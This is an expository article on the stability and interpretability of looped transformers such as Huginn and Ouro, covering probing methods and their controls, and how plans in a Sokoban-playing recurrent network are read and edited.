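The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over directly. In a model without injection or normalisation of the carried state, A leaves the old state unchanged, so its spectral radius is 1 and every loop adds to what is already there. With injection, a learned matrix combines the old state with the input. Random starting weights of the usual size then give A a spectral radius below 1 in very wide models. In three retrofitted models, the spectral radius was still below 1 after training, at between 0.45 and 0.52. This analysis doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the carried state. In the other models, the rest of the update can also affect stability.

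One of the unstable designs appeared very stable when measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two states and ignores their lengths. In this design, the state grew without limit while each layer's contribution became small relative to the state. The table shows the effect of a step of length 1 at right angles to the state's current direction.

| Length of the state before the step | Length of the step | Cosine similarity of old and new state | Step as a share of the state |
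|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.995 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99995 | 1% |

The state moves equally far in all three rows, but the cosine similarity approaches 1, so the state appears to converge. Blayney and colleagues recognised that this convergence was false because they had also plotted the length of the state.

The last column shows that dividing the step by the size of the state creates the same problem. A rule that accepts any change below 2 per cent would count the last row as converged. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) uses this kind of relative change, measured on 1,000 passages of text, to argue that Huginn and four sizes of Parcae approach fixed points. The conclusion is safe for Huginn, which rescales its state after every loop, and the distances Blayney and colleagues report support it for the Parcae model they tested.

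### What stability does for extra loops

Ouro gets worse when it runs beyond its trained depth and Huginn doesn't, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained small versions of Parcae, with about 140 million weights, in which a single number ρ replaced the matrix A and directly set the spectral radius of the linear part. They trained versions with ρ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, using an average of 8 loops and a maximum of 16, and then ran each version for up to 128 loops.

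With ρ at 1.0, the state kept growing, and the model's text predictions got steadily worse beyond the trained depth. Its attention also drifted away from the stages it had at 16 loops. In the stable versions, the size of the state and the quality of the predictions stayed level, and with ρ at 0.25 the stages remained close to their trained form. Since the training was otherwise almost the same, this is good evidence that stability protects a model from getting worse when it runs beyond its trained depth.

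Once a stable model's state has settled, the closing layers receive the same numbers after every further loop, so the prediction can't improve or get worse. Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether this kind of stability helps with reasoning or restricts it. They tested these small models on predicting text, not on solving problems.

Settling also limits what researchers can learn. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that once a loop has exactly reached its fixed point, certain measurements of the later loops don't narrow down the path that led there. For example, if skipping some late loops leaves the answer unchanged, that doesn't show that the early loops did nothing useful. To find out how a model reached its answer, researchers have to examine its states before they settle.

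### What the loops add to the state

Blayney and colleagues looked for the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in the states at every layer of every loop. They trained a linear probe at each of these points to score each possible answer, using the average state for the question combined with that answer. The highest-scoring answer is the probe's prediction. They also used a vocabulary readout, or logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an intermediate state to show which words that state makes most likely.

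In Huginn, the probe's accuracy rose steeply for about ten loops and then levelled off. We would expect this plateau once the state has settled, because a probe can't find more information in a state that no longer changes. The same input enters every loop, so the earlier improvement must come from what the loops do to the state. Some of it might only reflect the random starting numbers fading away, and comparing the results with those from an untrained model would help show what training contributed. Still, the rise is better evidence of processing than the settling that follows it.

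In Ouro, by contrast, the accuracy of the vocabulary readout falls and then recovers within each later loop. Ouro has no closing layers, so every loop has to end in a state suitable for predicting a word, and the first layers of the next loop have to convert that state back into one suitable for further processing.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a similar contrast using another method of reading the states. In Ouro, a concept disappears at the boundary between loops, and the next loop derives it again. In Huginn, a concept derived by the second or third loop remains readable through all sixteen, but this persistence comes from the injected input, not the recurrent state. Information may therefore persist in a settled state because each loop recreates it from the input.

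None of this shows that the loops work through a problem one step at a time. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this in Huginn with questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?". They told the model to give only the final answer, so any intermediate step had to happen inside the loops. Huginn answered 19 per cent of the 2,000 questions correctly. The researchers looked for reasoning only in 67 questions that it got right and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

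For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn first multiplies and then adds, "6" should rise in the ranking of likely tokens before "7" does. Lu and colleagues found that the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, generally with the answer ahead. At about the sixth loop, the order reversed in most examples, which they think could mean the model was re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result. They didn't investigate this further and concluded that there was little evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

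A readout can also miss a result that the model stores in some other form. Even within a single loop, what Lu and colleagues could read depended on the layer and the method. When they applied the output weights directly to the state after the block's last layer, they got words such as "friendships" and "impulse", but they got digits when they first passed the same state through the closing layers. They accept that subtler steps could exist and suggest using interventions to look for them.

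Huginn's results on harder problems also suggest that its loops are a poor substitute for writing out its reasoning. On GSM8K, when it could give only the final answer, its accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with 4 loops to 4.9 per cent with 32, and was 4.6 per cent with 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored at least 24.9 per cent.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested Ouro and Huginn on 200 GSM8K problems without written reasoning. Ouro solved 6.5 per cent after one loop, 20.0 after two and 23.0 after four, while Huginn solved 5.5 per cent after 32. Ouro was about four times as accurate, even though its state drifts and Huginn's settles. This doesn't show that drifting helps, because Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, according to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), and Huginn on only 0.8 trillion. Part of Ouro's improvement from the first loop to the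 second may also reflect a weak readout after the first. Still, Ouro's results show that a model can gain from looping without approaching a fixed point.

### Does the speed of settling show difficulty or correctness?

Even if every token settles, tokens that need more work might take longer. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this with MATH, a collection of mathematics problems graded from level 1 to 5. The share of tokens that settled differed by less than 3 percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels, and the number of times the most likely next token changed during the loops differed by less than 0.08 per token. The one exception was in Huginn, where these changes increased from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers in simple sums grew from one digit to three.

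The share of settled tokens isn't very sensitive, because it was already close to 100 per cent in half the models and doesn't record how quickly a token settled. The changes in the most likely token are more informative. But both measures average over all the tokens, and most words in a solution are routine, so extra work on a few decisive tokens could go unnoticed.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* finds instead that harder tasks take Ouro more loops. Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Ouro already favoured "Paris" at the end of the first loop. The two results may be compatible, since a fact and a calculation are different kinds of task, and Olszowiec and colleagues varied the difficulty within a single kind.

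In most of the models, the state kept changing long after the most likely next word was fixed. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, the most likely token after the first loop was already the final one for 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in an answer, but most of the change in the probabilities came later. Huginn was more gradual, with 33 per cent fixed after the first loop and 90 per cent only after 8 to 11 loops. Settling time is therefore a poor guide to when the next word is fixed in most of these models, let alone to whether that word is right.

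One comparison suggests that a model's loops can do more harm even as more of its tokens settle. Extra training on reasoning raised the share of settled tokens in the smaller Ouro model from 10–19 per cent to 40–62 per cent. Olszowiec and colleagues also measured how well each loop predicted the next word of the prompt, where the right answer is known. In the retrained model, the later loops made correct first predictions wrong more often (9.1 per cent) than they corrected wrong ones (7.0 per cent). This test measures how well the model predicts the wording of a problem, not how well it solves the problem.

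Settling is a much better sign that further loops would make little difference than that the network has processed its input. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a small language model that stops looping on each token when its successive outputs agree. The model matched the quality of running eight loops on every token, but used an average of 4.94. A separate network trained to predict how many loops each token needed saved almost nothing. These results come from one training run of a model with about 135 million weights.

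Further loops can also leave a wrong answer unchanged. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) includes tests of Huginn on synthetic tasks with up to 256 loops. Its accuracy was about 45 per cent at both 32 and 256 loops on one task, and stayed at practically zero throughout on another. Olszowiec and colleagues cite Luo and Yu (2026), who found in Huginn and Ouro that whether a loop agrees with the model's final answer is distinct from whether it is correct.

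None of these experiments ranks right and wrong answers by how fast the state settled, the way Helbling and colleagues did for Sudoku grids in *Flow Reasoning Models*. The nearest comparison, in Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), uses the content of the states. Kirin trained probes on a version of Ouro to predict whether its answers to logic questions would be correct. The probes read the states for the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin included only runs that had not stated an answer by then. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.758, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written.

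A probe could predict correct answers by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about how the reasoning was going. Kirin therefore tried a stronger baseline on another 1,164 questions, combining token confidence with simple facts about each question. This baseline predicted correct answers about as well as the probe did. But Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which kept the difficulty equal. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, which suggests that the states contain some information about whether a particular attempt will succeed.

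A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of that information was also in the text. The comparison within questions was inconclusive on GSM8K and on another version of Ouro. Kirin also tried to use the probes' results to improve Ouro's answers, for example by pushing its states in the directions that the probes associated with success, but none of these attempts worked. The experiments did not show that Ouro uses the information about the outcome that the probes detected.

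## A Sokoban player whose plans can be read and changed

Kirin could get some information from Ouro's states about whether an answer would be right, but changing those states did not improve the answers. Researchers have had more success with a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They have read plans from its state, changed them and seen the network carry out the new plans. None of these results depends on the state settling into a fixed point.

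A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and wall squares with equal numbers of boxes and targets. The player moves one square at a time and must get a box onto every target. It can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner can never be moved out, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Most levels in these studies have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, which it calls the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The network's state has the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers studied, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. At each update, small filters recalculate a square's numbers from the picture of the board and the previous numbers at that square and its neighbours. A shortcut also sends a summary of the whole board to every square.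 The network updates three times on the same picture before it chooses a move.

The network learns by trial and error, with rewards for finishing levels and a small penalty for every step. Guez and colleagues did not give it a program for predicting what a move will do or a particular method of planning, so it must learn any planning during training.

### How to build and check a probe

A probe can show whether the state contains a plan. Building one takes four steps.

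1. Run the network on many inputs and save its states.
2. Choose a property and label each state with the correct value.
3. Train a linear classifier on the labelled states. For each possible value, it multiplies every number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. The value with the highest total is its prediction.
4. Test the classifier on states from new inputs.

A probe's good test score alone doesn't show that the network computed the property. The property may have been obvious from the input, or the probe may have computed it. One control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If that probe does equally well, the network has not made the property any easier to read.

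Another control is a probe on an untrained network. Random weights also mix information from different parts of the input, which alone can make a property easier to read. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained network can be due to what that network learned.

A third control tests how much the probe can learn on its own. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, a probe trained to tell nouns from verbs could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train a second probe on random labels. Each word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "walk" might always count as a noun. The probe can only memorise these labels, because they have nothing to do with grammar. Selectivity is the accuracy on the true labels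 minus the accuracy on the random ones.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Probe | Accuracy on true labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90 | 52 | 38 |
| Large, with several layers | 94 | 89 | 5 |

The large probe is 94 per cent accurate, but it learns nonsense nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the state. The linear probe's 90 per cent is better evidence. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy when reading parts of speech. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe relied on something irrelevant, so the property could still be in the state.

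Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74 per cent on random labels, only 20 points below its score on the true ones, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the probe was highly selective. The paper questions whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. For example, a state that makes individual words easy to tell apart would help any probe memorise their labels.

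Random labels must also preserve any shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a language model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position in the text. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control.

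### Reading a plan from the state

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for two properties of each square on the Sokoban board: the direction in which the agent (the network acting as player) will next push a box off the square, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either can also be "never". Because these labels depend on what the agent went on to do, the researchers could only label a state after the level had ended.

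The smallest probes Bush and colleagues used read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. With five possible answers, such a probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights. They trained it on nearly 7 million labelled squares, taken from states in 3,000 levels, so it had little scope for memorising them. They tested it on 1,000 other levels.

The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be accurate without finding any part of a plan. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of accuracy. For the answer "up", it combines the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are right with the share of true "up" squares that the probe finds. The table shows averages of the scores that Bush and colleagues list for each of the five answers. The ranges run from the worst layer to the best.

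| Property | Squares the probe reads | Network's state | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 3 × 3 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent's steps | 1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's steps | 3 × 3 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |

A probe can read far more about future moves from the network's state than from the raw board. But a probe on one square of the board gets only that square's contents, while the state at that square also includes information from other squares. Some of the gap may come from this mixing, which would happen even in an untrained network.

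Bush and colleagues also probed the agent at 50 points during the first fifth of its training. Most of the rise in probe scores came early. This suggests that training produced the plans, but the agent's moves early in training may also be harder to predict from any state than its later ones. A cleaner control would run an untrained network on the same levels and try to predict the trained agent's moves from the untrained network's state.

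Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and probed it on harder levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also probed a network with separate layers and no recurrent state, and read future box pushes with an F1 score of 0.845. That network computes its plan from scratch in a single pass at every move, so a readable plan requires neither recurrence nor settling.

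### What extra updates do to the plan

To see how a plan develops, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each level. The picture stayed the same while the network updated its state 15 times. After each update, they read the plan and compared it with what the agent later did. The match improved over the 15 updates in all three layers.

They then designed levels in which a good plan depends on information from far away. The agent starts beside a box, which is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

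The decoded plans suggest why. In the longest corridors, the plan at first is to push the nearby box onto the nearby target. During the waiting steps, a planned route extends backward from the far end, and when it reaches the entrance, the plan changes to pushing that box out of the way. As with Bansal and colleagues' prefix sums, the number of updates the network needs depends on how much there is to work out.

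On ordinary levels of medium difficulty, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six waiting steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent. The gain came largely from avoiding hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. The success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 waiting steps. The agent solved one larger level with up to 16 waiting steps but failed it with 32 or more, while another level required 128.

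The agent also finds time for itself. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs it a little reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. (The agent cycles on the board here, which is different from a limit cycle in the state.)

If pacing gives the network time to improve a poor plan, plans should be worse than usual when a cycle begins and should improve faster than usual during it. On hard levels, the decoded plan's F1 score was 51 per cent at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 per cent at matching times in other runs. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 in the other runs.

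These are only correlations, so the researchers also intervened. Making the agent wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. When they replaced each cycle with an equally long wait, the agent took the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, and these agents replaced much of their pacing with waiting. These results make it hard to dismiss the pacing as aimless, though the researchers accept that a few cycles may be accidental.

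Both groups tracked the decoded plan but didn't measure how far the whole state moved between updates. A plan, like DT-Net's routes, can stay the same while the state keeps moving, so we don't know whether the Sokoban network settles during these waits.

One of Bush and colleagues' experiments suggests that the network doesn't always settle on a good plan. They removed the agent from the board so that the input could never change. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, but in some of these levels the decoded plan later disappeared completely. Since the input stayed the same, the state that held the plan can't have been a stable fixed point.

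### Readable but unused

Even a perfect probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose a network computes a direction and stores it in two units, but its readout uses only the first. A probe on the second unit would always find the direction, but overwriting that unit wouldn't change the network's output.

Taufeeque and colleagues found large differences between what they could read from the agent's state and what affected its actions. They edited the state just enough to raise the probe's score for a different answer to a chosen value, then checked whether the agent's action changed to match. The table shows their results on hard levels as percentages.

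| Property | F1 score of the probe | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The probes for the last three properties seem to read information that the agent hardly uses, or that it also stores somewhere else. The figure for box pushes is low partly because the agent often did not follow edits that would have made the level unsolvable. The researchers therefore also tried all three other directions for each push and counted a success if any of them worked. By this more generous measure, edits to box pushes succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, and edits to the agent's own moves succeeded 20.7 per cent of the time.

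### Making the agent follow another plan

Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's whole route. They designed levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and others in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent chose the short route when they didn't intervene, so an intervention succeeded only if it made the agent solve the level by the long one.

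They used the probe's own weights to do this. If g is the list of numbers at a square and w is the probe's list of weights for "never", the probe's score for "never" is w·g, the sum of each number times its weight. Adding w to the state changes the score to

w·(g + w) = w·g + w·w

which is always higher, because w·w is a sum of squares. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. For comparison, they did the same with random weights of similar overall size. The table shows the percentage of 200 levels of each kind that the agent solved by the long route, averaged over five probes.

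| Route | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | probe's | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path | random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route | probe's | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route | random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can turn the agent away from it. Results varied greatly between random probes. The trained probe's weights did much better in most cases, but for box routes in the first layer they led by only 25 percentage points.

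An intervention might also work by pushing the agent into a state that never occurs in normal play. Its response would then be weak evidence of how it usually chooses its moves. Bush and colleagues found that interventions were less successful when the added weights were multiplied by a large factor, and they attribute this to unfamiliar states. They did not show that their standard interventions keep the state within its normal range.

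Still, a badly disrupted agent would be unlikely to finish a level, and the interventions counted as successes only when it did. In another set of 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without extra time. Adding the probe's weights for the right plan let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed, although this depended on the layer and the property. General damage might stop an agent from taking a short route, but it is a poor explanation for why an agent would avoid its usual mistake.

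Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) designed a gentler test in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that seemed to hold parts of a plan. They then erased what these channels had carried over from earlier and let the network recalculate them from the current picture. This removes stored plans but keeps the numbers closer to those that occur in training. The success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 41.3 per cent when they erased only 37 of the planning channels, chosen at random, and by 10.5 per cent when they erased the 37 other channels, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

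The same paper helps explain why edits to the agent's own moves had such different effects in the two earlier studies. The agent follows its own planned steps only when it isn't pushing a box; otherwise, it follows the box's route. Bush and colleagues' agent had to walk to the boxes, so its own route mattered, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tested all kinds of moves, including pushes. Their earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Editing the channels for the agent's moves directly worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits using the probe.

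### How the network extends a plan

Because the plan is visible in individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could examine the filters that build it. Suppose four squares in a row are A, B, C and D, with a box on A and a target on D. The plan is to push the box right from A, B and C.

In an idealised version of what they found, filters that respond to the picture begin by switching on the "right" channel at A, where the box is, and at C, next to the target. Other filters then copy that activity one square forward or backward along the channel's direction. The two ends of the route meet at B, which completes the plan. Separate filters start a turn by passing activity to the channel for another direction. These turning filters are weaker, so a route normally continues straight until something blocks it.

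Walls produce negative activity, and the filters that extend a route also carry this negative activity back along it. A route that runs into a wall therefore fades from the blocked end, and another can take its place. In one level, a route extending backward from a target hit a wall, faded and was replaced by one that worked. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

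If two routes for the same box remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is active. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network held several plans at once. But the later analysis shows two routes active at the same time, and both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections that let them suppress each other.

The network usually prefers a shorter route, but the researchers found no stored measure of length in these channels. A shorter route tends to connect first because each update extends a route by only a few squares.

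This explanation also led to a successful prediction. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls, and in 2024 it had failed on a winding 16 × 16 level no matter how much extra time it had. When the researchers made the route-extending filters 1.2 times as strong, it solved that level and similar ones up to 25 × 25, and at 1.4 times it solved a 40 × 40 level. They had to replace the original readout, which accepts only one board size, but they didn't retrain the filters. It would be hard to choose this change without knowing roughly what the filters do. They also found the same kinds of filter in four other trained networks.

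### Could the plan be a collection of local patterns?

A sceptic might say that the network has only learned which moves usually go with which arrangements of nearby squares. For example, a box beside a target usually goes onto it, and a box in a passage usually continues along it. A linear probe could pick up these habits from the network's state, and they could be mistaken for a plan. Probe scores on the raw board give this some support, because a probe that sees a 3 × 3 patch does twice as well as one that sees a single square.

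Nearby squares alone can't explain the agent's choices in the corridor levels. When it has too little time, the agent follows the local habit of pushing the first box onto the adjacent target. With more updates on the same picture, it does the opposite, because of a box up to 14 squares away. In other levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and the decoded plan changed to go around it. The wall examples are hand-picked, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does.

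Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to predict each channel from what is visible at a square, such as a box or an empty target. The correlation was below 20 per cent for every channel. Adding the agent's future moves raised it to 66 per cent for the channels that hold box routes. This result isn't decisive either, because the comparison left out patterns that span several squares.

The individual filters are local and respond to simple patterns, as the sceptic says. But the network applies them repeatedly, and each application uses the results of the last, so a wall at one end of a route can change the first push at the other end. A method can use the structure of a whole problem even if every step is local, as dead-end filling does in mazes.

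However, the method sometimes fails. Bush and colleagues sometimes removed a wall to open a shorter route after the network had formed its plan. The plan changed to use the new route in some levels but not in others. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level that most people would find easy, in which the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target.
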